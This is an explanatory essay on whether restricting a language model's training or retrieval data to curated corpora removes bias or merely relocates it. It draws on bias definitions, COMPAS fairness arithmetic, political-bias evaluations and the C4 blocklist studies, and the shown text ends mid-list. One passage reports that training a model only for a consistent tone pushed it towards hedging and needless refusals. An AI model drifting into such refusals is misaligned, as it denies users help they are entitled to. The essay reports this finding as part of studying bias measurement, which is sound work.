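# Does narrowing a language model to a curated corpus remove bias or relocate it?

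## How a model is narrowed, and why that is expected to remove bias

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large amount of existing text, most of it from the web. Narrowing a model means restricting what it learns from, or what it answers from, to a curated corpus, which is a body of text that someone selected by stated or unstated criteria instead of gathering it in bulk. Developers narrow models for reasons that include copyright, cost and accuracy in a specialist field. They also do it to reduce bias, on the theory that a model acquires bias from the open internet and that better text would remove it. Narrowing might remove bias, meaning that the bias falls and nothing comparable rises elsewhere, or relocate it, meaning that bias falls on one measure but rises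 on another for a different group, topic or task.

### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error. Developers repeat this across trillions of tokens. The model learns associations about groups such as nurses or immigrants from this text, without anyone writing them in as rules. For example, if "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, the weights come to reflect this.

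Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) conclude in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that a model's output will largely lack whatever its training text lacks. This is the most basic reason to expect the choice of text to matter. It also means that a developer who leaves out an offensive page loses whatever was useful in it.

The training text comes from "almost the entire internet", according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Most developers draw at least partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this archive is not a random sample. Its crawler started from a crowdsourced list of addresses in 2008, and the archive favours wikis, news sites and blogs and is heavily skewed towards English.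 An active minority of users writes most of what is on the web in any case.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that pretraining GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation). To produce InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, which took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and then trained it on human rankings of answers, which took 60. Despite this much smaller amount of training, the people who judged the outputs preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of gender and social bias.

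### Five places to narrow a model

The mildest form of narrowing is filtering web text, in which a developer discards pages from a bulk crawl. A quality filter keeps text that resembles chosen examples of good writing. The CCNet pipeline, for instance, scores each page by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts its text, and drops the pages it predicts poorly. A blocklist discards any page that contains a listed word. The text that remains still comes from the kind of people who write web pages. Filtering is also routine, so a model trained on the raw internet is a somewhat unrealistic point of comparison. Even GPT-3, as Türkoğlu notes, was trained on filtered Common Crawl text mixed with curated collections.

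To pretrain only on selected sources, the developer starts with an empty list and decides what to admit. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) presents one such collection, a healthcare corpus of more than 89 billion tokens, and Microsoft's small model phi-1.5 was trained mostly on machine-written text in the style of textbooks. The developer controls all the pretraining data and can keep out the open web entirely. This doesn't change what the admitted sources contain, or the later training in which people write example answers and rank outputs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers.

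Most organisations cannot afford pretraining, so they take an existing model and fine-tune it on specialist text such as medical articles or financial reports. This text is only the last and smallest part of the model's training data. Fine-tuning starts from weights already shaped by web text, and only testing can establish how much of that influence the specialist text removes.

Retrieval-augmented generation restricts the documents a model is given and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, the system searches a document collection and places the passages it finds in front of the model, which uses them to answer. Stryker, in *What is a domain-specific LLM?*, an explainer for IBM, describes the answer as made by "blending its training with the retrieved data", so the model still draws on its training even when the collection is closed. The choice of collection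 can greatly affect factual accuracy. Türkoğlu recounts a small test in which a system with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named world leaders of 2016 70% of the time and those of 2018 only 4% of the time. Swapping the copy changed the answers without retraining the model. But the model's habits of phrasing and emphasis, and its assumptions about a typical patient or borrower, come from its training, and the documents may or may not override them.

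Lastly, an organisation can train a model on its own records. Stryker gives the example of a law firm that retrains a model on thousands of its memos, e-mails and briefs, so that the model picks up the lawyers' style and the steps of their reasoning. This is usually fine-tuning, so the general model underneath remains. It differs from training on textbooks, which describe a field, because a firm's files document what its own staff decided. A model that learns to imitate those files also learns the staff's habits, good and bad, and restricting the model to the files does not remove them.

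In practice, systems combine these forms of narrowing. Stryker's law firm then connects its retrained model to a database of current statutes and case summaries, so a single answer could draw on filtered web text, the firm's old e-mails and a recent ruling. When such a system gives a skewed answer, it may take some work to find out which source caused it.

### The assumption in its holders' words

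People who build narrowed systems tend to state their expectations modestly. One example is GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that the research institute TNO is developing with money from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for including a dataset: it must be useful, its licence must permit commercial use, and it should not contain a large amount of harmful and biased data. They name Reddit and Common Crawl as sources that may be rich in discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions. They hope to reduce harmful bias and offensive content in the corpus by "selecting mostly heavily curated and moderated content".

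Van Oort and colleagues hope to reduce bias in the dataset, which is a more modest aim than removing it from the model. They attribute bias to the under-representation of many demographic groups in any large corpus and to the presence of offensive material. Choosing moderated text addresses the second cause, but has no obvious benefit for groups who write little of that text. Of the corpus's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, 14.1 billion come from the documents of municipal councils and similar bodies, and only 0.04 billion are ordinary web content. The team also kept some archival collections that it knew contained a lot of harmful content, because it judged their historical value for Dutch culture to be worth the risk.

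It is hard to isolate a corpus from other models' training data. About a fifth of the Dutch tokens are either YouTube transcripts that a model translated into Dutch or facts from the Wikidata database that another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, rephrased. The team included machine-written text only where it could trace the content to a lawful source, but the wording still comes from models with their own training data.

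In Enterprise AI World's *Guarding Against Bias When Training Language Models*, Michael Allen, chief technology officer of the software company Laserfiche, says that prominent models show bias "because the data being fed into LLMs is on the internet", and that this data does not fully represent the world in which businesses operate. One proposed remedy is to build a model from scratch, which gives an organisation full control over its datasets and lets it adjust them. For retrieval systems, Mary Osborne of the analytics company SAS says in Enterprise AI World that organisations control the documents, so they can find and mitigate biases before the documents reach the model. The same article warns that users can only minimise biased outputs, not eliminate them.

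Chicago Booth's *Specialized Data Could Improve AI* makes the case for narrowing in finance, with fewer reservations. It presents BeanCounter, a corpus of 159 billion tokens that Siyan Wang and Bradford Levy assembled from company filings and disclosures. According to the article, Common Crawl brings in the misinformation and bias of billions of web pages, while companies can face legal consequences for misstatements in their filings. The researchers envision systems that learn from professional rather than social sources and so deliver "more reliable and unbiased insights".

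In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, probably the field's best-known call for curation, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that large, uncurated web collections over-represent dominant views and harm marginalised people. But they don't promise that curation will produce neutral text. They ask developers to decide thoughtfully what to include, to seek out communities that the web under-represents, and to collect only as much as they can document within their budget. They value documentation because it makes developers accountable by letting outsiders see what was chosen and object to it. They are also wary of curating by deletion, since a filter that removes sexual vocabulary can silence online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves. Finally, they argue that any measurement of a system's biases must refer to particular social contexts, which means a corpus cannot be called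 unbiased without specifying a context.

### The argument and its two premises

The assumption is that a model's bias comes from the web and that the chosen text lacks that bias, so a model narrowed to the chosen text will be free of it, or at least have less of it.

There is good evidence that the web supplies a lot of bias. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. They also cite an investigation that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. But the argument for narrowing requires the web to be the main source of bias, so that little remains once a developer removes web text.

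The claim about the chosen text also has some support. Wang and Levy found that BeanCounter mentions demographic groups about as often as Common Crawl does, but more politely. For example, the text around the word "Asian" was about 72% less toxic on average, according to Perspective, an automatic classifier. When they continued the pretraining of two small models on BeanCounter, toxic output fell by 18 to 33%. This improvement in tone doesn't show whether a bank's model would treat two equally creditworthy applicants alike, because a corpus can be polite without meeting the standard of equal treatment. The toxicity scores are also an imperfect measure, since Bender and colleagues note that Perspective tends to give higher scores to sentences that name marginalised groups.

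Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the chosen text replaces the web text, and in most narrowed systems it does not. Fine-tuning, retrieval and training on one's own records usually add chosen text to a model that has already learned from the web, and filtering removes only some of the web text. Only pretraining on selected sources fits the argument as stated. According to Enterprise AI World, organisations rarely do this because few have the data scientists for it.

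### Other ways for bias to get in

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996) divided bias in computer systems into three kinds by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, and would exist without the computer. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. Emergent bias appears only when people use a system, for instance when its users or their circumstances differ from those its designers expected.

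Choosing better text mainly affects pre-existing bias, and only the part that comes from documents. Labelers who rank a model's answers introduce their own preferences directly, and better text does not change those.

Curation can itself introduce technical bias. Ziems and colleagues observe that language-identification software is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little written material, so a pipeline that keeps only text the software recognises will lose such writing, whatever its subject. The GPT-NL team noticed that a Dutch-language filter might score dialect as less Dutch and discard it. The team therefore inspected samples by hand, especially those close to the cut-off, and set the thresholds separately for each dataset. This approach takes labour and depends on someone thinking to check.

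Emergent bias is a particular risk for a corpus fixed at one moment. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for a system that keeps reproducing older, less inclusive language after social norms have changed. The more a curator relies on out-of-copyright books and archives, the more outdated the corpus's language is likely to be from the start. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that their public corpus contains little recent information about the world compared with web-based collections. To compensate, the project trains GPT-NL on roughly 25 billion more Dutch tokens, which it obtained through agreements with Dutch news publishers and other partners and will not release.

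## Bias is measured against a standard

A developer who wants to know whether narrowing made a model less biased must first decide what an unbiased model would do. People who argue about a model's bias often disagree about this standard rather than about what the model outputs. For example, a model that usually writes "she" after mentioning a nurse doesn't treat the sexes equally, but it may describe the nursing workforce fairly accurately.

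### Bias as departure from a norm

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, take "bias" to mean "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical (such as the true value in a population), moral or legal, so the same thing can be biased by one standard but not by another. They point out that women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either is unjust depends on a moral standard and on how people come to enter or stay out of these professions.

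Danks and London also imagine a self-driving car whose training data come only from Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it has a good deal relative to driving across the United States. Similarly, a model trained on one hospital's notes could match that hospital's patients closely and misjudge patients elsewhere. A model that reproduces its corpus perfectly has no bias relative to that corpus, so the corpus can't be the standard for judging whether narrowing worked.

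A developer sometimes has good reason to use training data that don't match the facts. Danks and London suggest that if a system will help allocate healthcare, and the current allocation is unjust, the developer might train it on data that reflect the desired distribution. Such data would be biased by a statistical standard, but using them could make the system unbiased by a moral standard. This argument supports a kind of curation that is not presented as neutral.

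The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a related view in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) summarises his account as saying that a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Random errors don't count because they aren't systematic, and the norm must be genuine because people follow many norms that they shouldn't. For example, an admissions office that faithfully applied a rule against admitting women would still be biased.

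But not every systematic departure looks like a bias. A critical review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a basketball referee who misapplies the same rule every time, equally often against both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules, but most people would call this incompetence. Kelly acknowledges a similar problem with someone who makes systematic mistakes in long division. He replies that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use, so it may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks the difference is too large to be marginal.

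The reviewer's objection has some merit for language models. A model that gets every patient's dose wrong in the same way is inaccurate and perhaps dangerous, but calling this bias would make every consistent failure a bias. It seems better to count a departure from the standard as bias only if it favours or disfavours some group, viewpoint or topic compared with others.

Johnson defends a different account, on which bias is whatever leads a reasoner to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. People, for example, judge whether a shaded circle is a bump or a hollow by assuming that light comes from above. Learning algorithms need such assumptions too, as the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980, because past examples alone never determine what to predict about a new case. On this view, a language model without bias could not predict the next word.

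Kelly answers in *In Defense of Bias* that many typical cases of bias are not best understood this way. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to Kelly's claim that the word "bias" has a second, non-pejorative sense, as when someone calls a coin biased. These disputes make little difference to anyone testing a model. Johnson agrees that her account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones, and such a theory would seem to need norms.

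### Two official definitions

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the two main international standards organisations, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. This definition includes the comparison that Kelly's lacks, but it leaves out the norm. Under this definition, a spam filter is biased against spam. ISO/IEC accepts this consequence because a classifier that treated everything equally would give everything the same label.

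ISO/IEC uses a separate term, fairness, for the moral judgement. It describes fair treatment as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. This description works well enough when facts and norms agree. ISO/IEC also warns that reducing one kind of bias, such as societal bias, can introduce or increase another, such as statistical bias.

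In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe bias in three contexts rather than settling on a single definition. In the statistical context, they call a system biased when its behaviour is systematically inaccurate. They consider this too narrow to cover the risks, so they add a legal context, where US courts distinguish unequal treatment from unequal effect, and a cognitive and societal context.

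Schwartz and colleagues also sort biases by source into systemic, statistical and human. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions. It doesn't require prejudice, because a majority can disadvantage a group just by following existing rules. This makes it hard to equate bias with inaccuracy, since a model that reports a group's absence from a profession is accurate even if an institution's rules kept the group out. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the risk of bias can't be reduced to zero.

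The ISO/IEC definition lets a tester detect a difference without first deciding what is right. To call that difference a fault, the tester needs the kind of norm that Kelly, like Danks and London, has in mind. From here on, "bias" means a systematic departure from a stated standard that falls unevenly across groups, viewpoints or topics.

### A worked example

Let M(x) be how often a model gives a certain output on prompt x, and S(x) how often it would do so if it met the standard. The bias of model M against standard S is the average gap over n prompts:

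B(M, S) = (1/n) × Σ [M(x) − S(x)]

The sign of the gap gives the direction of the bias. Random errors tend to cancel in the average, which leaves the systematic part, but opposite biases cancel too. A model that overstates the share of women by 20 points among nurses and understates it by 20 points among engineers has an average gap of zero across the two. It is therefore safer to average over many runs and rewordings of one kind of prompt, and to report each kind separately.

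Suppose women make up 87% of nurses, and a model completes "the nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time and "he" the rest of the time. After a developer narrows the model to a curated corpus, it uses "she" 60% of the time. These figures are illustrative.

| Standard | Rate of "she" that meets it | Gap before narrowing | Gap after narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce share | 87% | +3 points | −27 points |
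| Parity | 50% | +40 points | +10 points |

Narrowing removed three quarters of the bias when measured against parity, but it turned a small overstatement into a large understatement when measured against the workforce. The model's behaviour is the same in both rows, so further testing of this prompt cannot show whether the model improved.

Even "true to the facts" is an ambiguous standard. A model guessing the sex of one unknown nurse is most accurate if it always writes "she", which is right 87% of the time. A model that writes "she" at random in 87% of cases matches the workforce but is right only about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). A developer who wants accuracy still has to choose between accurate guesses about individuals and an accurate picture of the profession.

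In this example, a model that wrote "she" exactly 87% of the time would have no statistical bias measured against the workforce, but it would still be 37 points from parity. That seems to conflict with Emory and Grossman's claim, in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026), that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, though the reverse is false. Danks and London seem closer to the truth when they observe that a statistically unbiased system can still violate a legal standard, because it uses information the law forbids it to use.

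### Tests for removal and relocation

Narrowing has removed a bias only if the bias falls, measured against the same reference standard before and after, and no comparable bias rises elsewhere, including at another stage of the system. If the bias falls but a comparable one rises elsewhere, narrowing has relocated it.

With parity as the standard, the nurse result passes the first test. Suppose the developer then tries "the engineer said that" and finds that the rate of "she" has dropped from 40% to 15%. The parity gap for engineers has grown from 10 points to 35, almost as much as the gap for nurses shrank, so narrowing the model has relocated the bias. If the gaps for engineers and every other occupation tested had stayed level or fallen, the developer could fairly say that narrowing removed bias, at least for those occupations.

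The workforce gap for nurses grows because moving the model towards parity takes it away from the workforce figure. This gap concerns the same group and the same task, and it appears only when the tester switches standards. It may be a reason to reconsider the standard, but it isn't evidence that a bias has moved. Keeping this distinction also guards against selective reporting, since a developer who reports whichever gap has fallen can present almost any change as progress.

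The second test is harder to pass than the first, and harder to run. It requires measuring gaps for groups and tasks that nobody set out to fix, and the list of those is endless. If testers measure enough of them, some gap will rise by chance, so they need enough runs to tell a real rise from noise. They must also judge what counts as "comparable", since a few points on a loan decision may matter more than thirty on a pronoun. One solid counterexample can establish relocation, but a finding of removal covers only what the testers checked.

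Emory and Grossman compare correcting a biased system to solving a Rubik's cube, where work on one face disrupts the others. Developers who find that a system ranks one group too low may adjust the model's weights to compensate, but the size of the adjustment reflects their own assumptions, which can introduce new biases. The comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that correcting bias always relocates it, and a Rubik's cube can be solved despite the disruption along the way.

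### Standards that cannot all be met

A model obviously can't write "she" both 87% and 50% of the time. Two standards can also conflict, though less obviously, when both demand equality between groups. The best-known case comes from criminal justice.

COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating did reoffend. Both findings were correct, but they measured different things.

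Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why the two findings go together. For any group and any cut-off for "high risk",

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk rating. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but get a low-risk rating. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. Northpointe's standard was equal PPV across groups, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. ProPublica's was equal FPR and equal FNR across groups, which she calls error rate balance.

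The identity comes from counting people. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 of every 1,000 people will reoffend. A score with an FNR of 0.2 rates 80% of those 500, or 400 people, as high-risk. If its PPV is 0.8, those 400 are 80% of all high-risk ratings, so there are 500 such ratings and 100 of them are mistaken. Those 100 are all among the 500 people who won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20%.

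A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.2 and the same PPV and FNR. Of the 200 who will reoffend, 160 are rated high risk, making up 80% of the group's 200 high-risk ratings. The other 40 ratings go to some of the 800 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only 5%. Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high risk in the first group, though a high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

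In the Florida data that Chouldechova analyses, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, out of 6,150 defendants in total. If positive predictive value and the false negative rate had been equal across the two groups, this difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

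The conflict disappears only if base rates are equal or the score never wrongly rates anyone high risk. Otherwise, a designer who wants equal error rates has to accept that a high-risk rating means different things for different groups. Whether that is worse than unequal error rates depends on how people use the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties are a year apart, the 15-point difference in false positive rates above adds an average of 1.8 months to the penalties of innocent members of the first group. Where a high-risk rating brings help instead of punishment, as some American probation services intend, the same difference would benefit that group.

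The same arithmetic applies when a language model sorts loan applicants or patients into two classes. Training on better text might make the model more accurate, which would reduce the conflict. Raising PPV from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example lowers the false positive rates to about 9% and 2%. But as long as the base rates differ and the model produces some false positives, no corpus will make it satisfy both standards.

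### Truth and political balance

Truth looks like the safest standard for a curator to adopt, because a model trained only on plain facts seems likely to be politically neutral. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tested something close to this using reward models, which score a language model's possible answers during training so that the language model learns to produce high-scoring answers.

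They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: facts about entities drawn from Wikipedia, school-style science questions, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by other models. For each dataset, they trained models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. They then had all twelve models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the twelve gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

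Fulay and colleagues checked whether political content hidden among the facts could explain the lean. They found very little, about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before the training runs that gave these results. They also considered style, since a reward model might penalise right-leaning statements if they shared a feature with false ones, such as more negations. A very simple model that uses only short runs of words showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that case. For the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to the lean of the full models.

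The lean also varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on climate, energy and labour unions, and right-leaning ones scoring higher on taxation. Perhaps some of the left-leaning statements, such as those on climate, fit the scientific evidence better. But many political statements are mainly about values, and a model that scores truth should not favour either side on those. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which issues are politically charged. The title of a later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), states a similar idea as a finding.

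This result is a warning to curators that a dataset nearly free of politics can still yield a model with a political lean. But it doesn't show that the facts caused the lean. The experiment included no reward models trained the same way for an unrelated purpose, and Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for other aims. GPT-3.5 also wrote the political statements, and may have phrased one side's more persuasively.

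*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) surveys many studies and reports that most leading models show a mild to strong left lean, especially on polarised topics, although some research finds that the direction depends on the topic. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) questions how those studies measured the lean. The studies typically made models agree or disagree with set statements, as in the Political Compass Test. Such a test can't distinguish a model that holds liberal positions from one whose forced answers happen to fall on the liberal side of those questions.

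The model studied in *The Neutral Mask* gave balanced answers when it could write freely, but a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, placed nearly all its scores slightly on the Republican side. The same model might therefore appear to lean left on a forced-choice test, right on a probe, and neither way in the text that users read. For most purposes the text seems the best thing to measure, since it is what reaches people. But the forced choices matter to a developer who uses the model to pick between fixed options.

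### How laboratories define political bias

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a definition of political bias based on written answers instead of quiz responses. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's political views, inflaming them, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and declining to engage without good reason. Anthropic's method, Paired Prompts, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political viewpoints and compares the answers. The test set covers nine kinds of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which uses the method in its own experiments.

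OpenAI's definition describes the qualities of a good answer, so a grader can find fault with a single answer. Anthropic's depends mainly on symmetry, which a grader can judge only by comparing answers in pairs. A model that cheered on every user's politics with equal warmth would look even-handed in a paired comparison, but OpenAI's graders would mark it down for inflaming both users. A model that politely declined to discuss one party's policies but wrote at length about the other's would do badly under both definitions.

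Symmetry has more than one part. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures whether a model keeps the same tone across paired prompts and whether it is equally helpful. Training for consistent tone alone pushed the model towards hedging, refusals and on-the-one-hand answers, which make it easy to sound the same about everyone. Training for consistent helpfulness alone pushed it to argue uncritically for whatever position the prompt asked for, and left the covert bias in place. The remedy was to train for both at once. The shift towards hedging resembles relocation, but being equally evasive with everyone makes a model less useful without making it more biased.

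These measures don't assess which side is right. A model that argued equally well for and against human-caused climate change would score perfectly on symmetry but poorly on accuracy. A developer could reasonably want symmetry on questions of value and accuracy on questions of fact, but would then need to decide which questions are which. Fulay and colleagues note that the boundary shifts because a factual question can become political, as climate change did.

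### Is the choice of standard a matter of taste?

If every claim of bias depends on a standard, and people hold different standards, bias may seem subjective. Kelly's account even predicts much disagreement about it. As Johnson explains, people tend to check themselves against their own norms, find that they comply, and conclude that they are unbiased, while they judge others by norms those others may not share. Similarly, a curated corpus will probably seem neutral to its curator, whose own sense of neutrality guided the selection.

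Some standards are still easier to defend than others. Some disputes about standards are about facts. Labour statistics can settle whether women make up 87% of nurses, once it is clear which country and year the model should describe. Other disputes depend on the system's purpose. ISO/IEC gives the example of age, which may be an unacceptable basis for judging job applicants but essential for evaluating a medical treatment. Someone who defended the same rule about age in both settings would have to explain why the difference doesn't matter, and might not be able to.

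The choice of standard for the nurse can also be justified by how the text will be used. If a model is forecasting demand for uniforms, the workforce share is clearly the better standard. If it is writing careers advice for schoolchildren, there is a good case for parity, because the advice may influence who becomes a nurse.

Some disagreements about standards will remain. Danks and London discuss whether a self-driving car may give its passengers' safety extra weight over that of people outside, and conclude that any design will strike someone as biased. It is a political question who has the right to settle such matters for everyone else. But once a standard is fixed, even people who reject it can measure and confirm a model's distance from it. Someone who thinks parity is the wrong goal for pronouns can still agree that the narrowed model missed it by ten points. If the choice of standard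 is disputed, a tester can report the result against each one.

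## Filtering web text: what is discarded, and whose

Filtering web text is the most common form of narrowing, and it is fairly easy to study because researchers can compare the pages a filter discards with the pages it keeps. Few filters contain rules about groups of people, apart from some listed slurs. But a filter still reduces the share of a corpus that is by or about a group if it discards that text more often than other text.

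### How the filters decide

A blocklist is the simplest filter. It ignores context, so it can discard a guide to sexual health for containing the same word as a pornographic story.

A toxicity classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer discards everything above a chosen cut-off. Perspective, the classifier behind the BeanCounter toxicity scores, was trained on forum comments that people had labelled as obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to an identity group. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied Perspective to C4, a large collection of English web pages. A cut-off of 0.95 discarded 2% of the text, and one of 0.3 discarded 39%. Perspective's documentation recommends cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

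A quality filter looks for text to keep. For GPT-3, OpenAI used logistic regression, which computes

P(high quality | text) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

Here x records the words and short word sequences in the text, w holds a weight for each, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until text from a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and books, scores close to 1 and random web text scores close to 0. The developer then keeps a page if its score passes a threshold.

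In this procedure, "high quality" just means that a text came from the reference collection. Nobody reads the pages and grades them. If training uses equal amounts of reference text and web text, a well-fitted classifier approximates

P(high quality | text) = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is the probability of such a text in the reference collection and p_web is its probability on the web at large. So a page scores highly when its kind of text is much more common in the reference collection than on the web. A clear and accurate page can score badly if the web is full of pages like it.

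### How filtering changes a group's share

Let s be a group's share of the corpus before filtering, and r its retention rate, the fraction of its text that the filter keeps. For group g,

new share of g = (s_g × r_g) / Σ (s_h × r_h)

The sum runs over every group h and equals the fraction of the whole corpus that survives. A group's share therefore falls if its retention rate is below the overall rate and rises if it is above. Suppose a group wrote 10% of a corpus, and a filter keeps 60% of that group's text and 90% of everyone else's. The group's new share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.81), or about 7%. A harsher filter that discarded 90% of every group's text would leave all the shares unchanged.

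This calculation uses the unfiltered corpus as its baseline, so it isolates the filter's effect but doesn't show whether the original shares were fair. The shares in web text are clearly unfair when measured against the population.

### The C4 blocklist

Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the best-known study of a blocklist. Google had built C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl to train its T5 models. Its software dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages it could not identify as English with at least 99% probability. It also dropped every page with a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

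The blocklist removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, reducing the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The blocklist removed a good deal of ordinary writing along with the pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Among words for identities, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the team judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were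 about same-sex marriage or dating.

The team estimated whose English the blocklist discarded by using a model that sorts text by dialect. Other researchers had fitted the model to 60 million tweets and US census data on race. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of those in the remaining category.

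After filtering, 97.8% of the pages were in White-aligned English, 0.07% in African American English and 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English. The share formula implies that African American English made up about 0.11% of the pages before the blocklist, which cut that share by nearly two fifths. The share may already have been low because earlier filtering steps removed some of this writing, or because a model fitted to tweets does not recognise the dialect on web pages. Either way, a developer who removed only the blocklist would still have a corpus with almost no text that the model recognises as African American English.

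Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text. They expect models trained on the filtered text to perform poorly on text from and about the excluded groups, though they didn't train a model to check. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave worse answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, especially if the prompts contained typos. They mention that filtering training data can limit a model's grasp of a dialect. But they tested Rufus from the outside, so they could not separate the effect of filtering from the scarcity of text in those dialects on the web.

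The pages that passed the blocklist contained biases of their own. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model built on T5 with 294,000 questions that each compared people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model was biased in favour of "Jewish" and against "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. The team did not show that this text caused the model's bias. But a blocklist can't detect associations like these, because they don't require rude words.

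### Whose writing passes as high quality

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. The reference collection contains 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and a copy of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2. The classifier, trained to tell this text from 240 million words of Common Crawl, was about 92% accurate.

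They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. These papers all belong to one genre, and the researchers could match each school to local census data. For 968 of the schools, they ran a regression to separate factors that tend to go together, such as wealth and education. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with an average score about one percentage point higher:

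- a county population that is 14 points more urban
- 17 points more adults with college degrees
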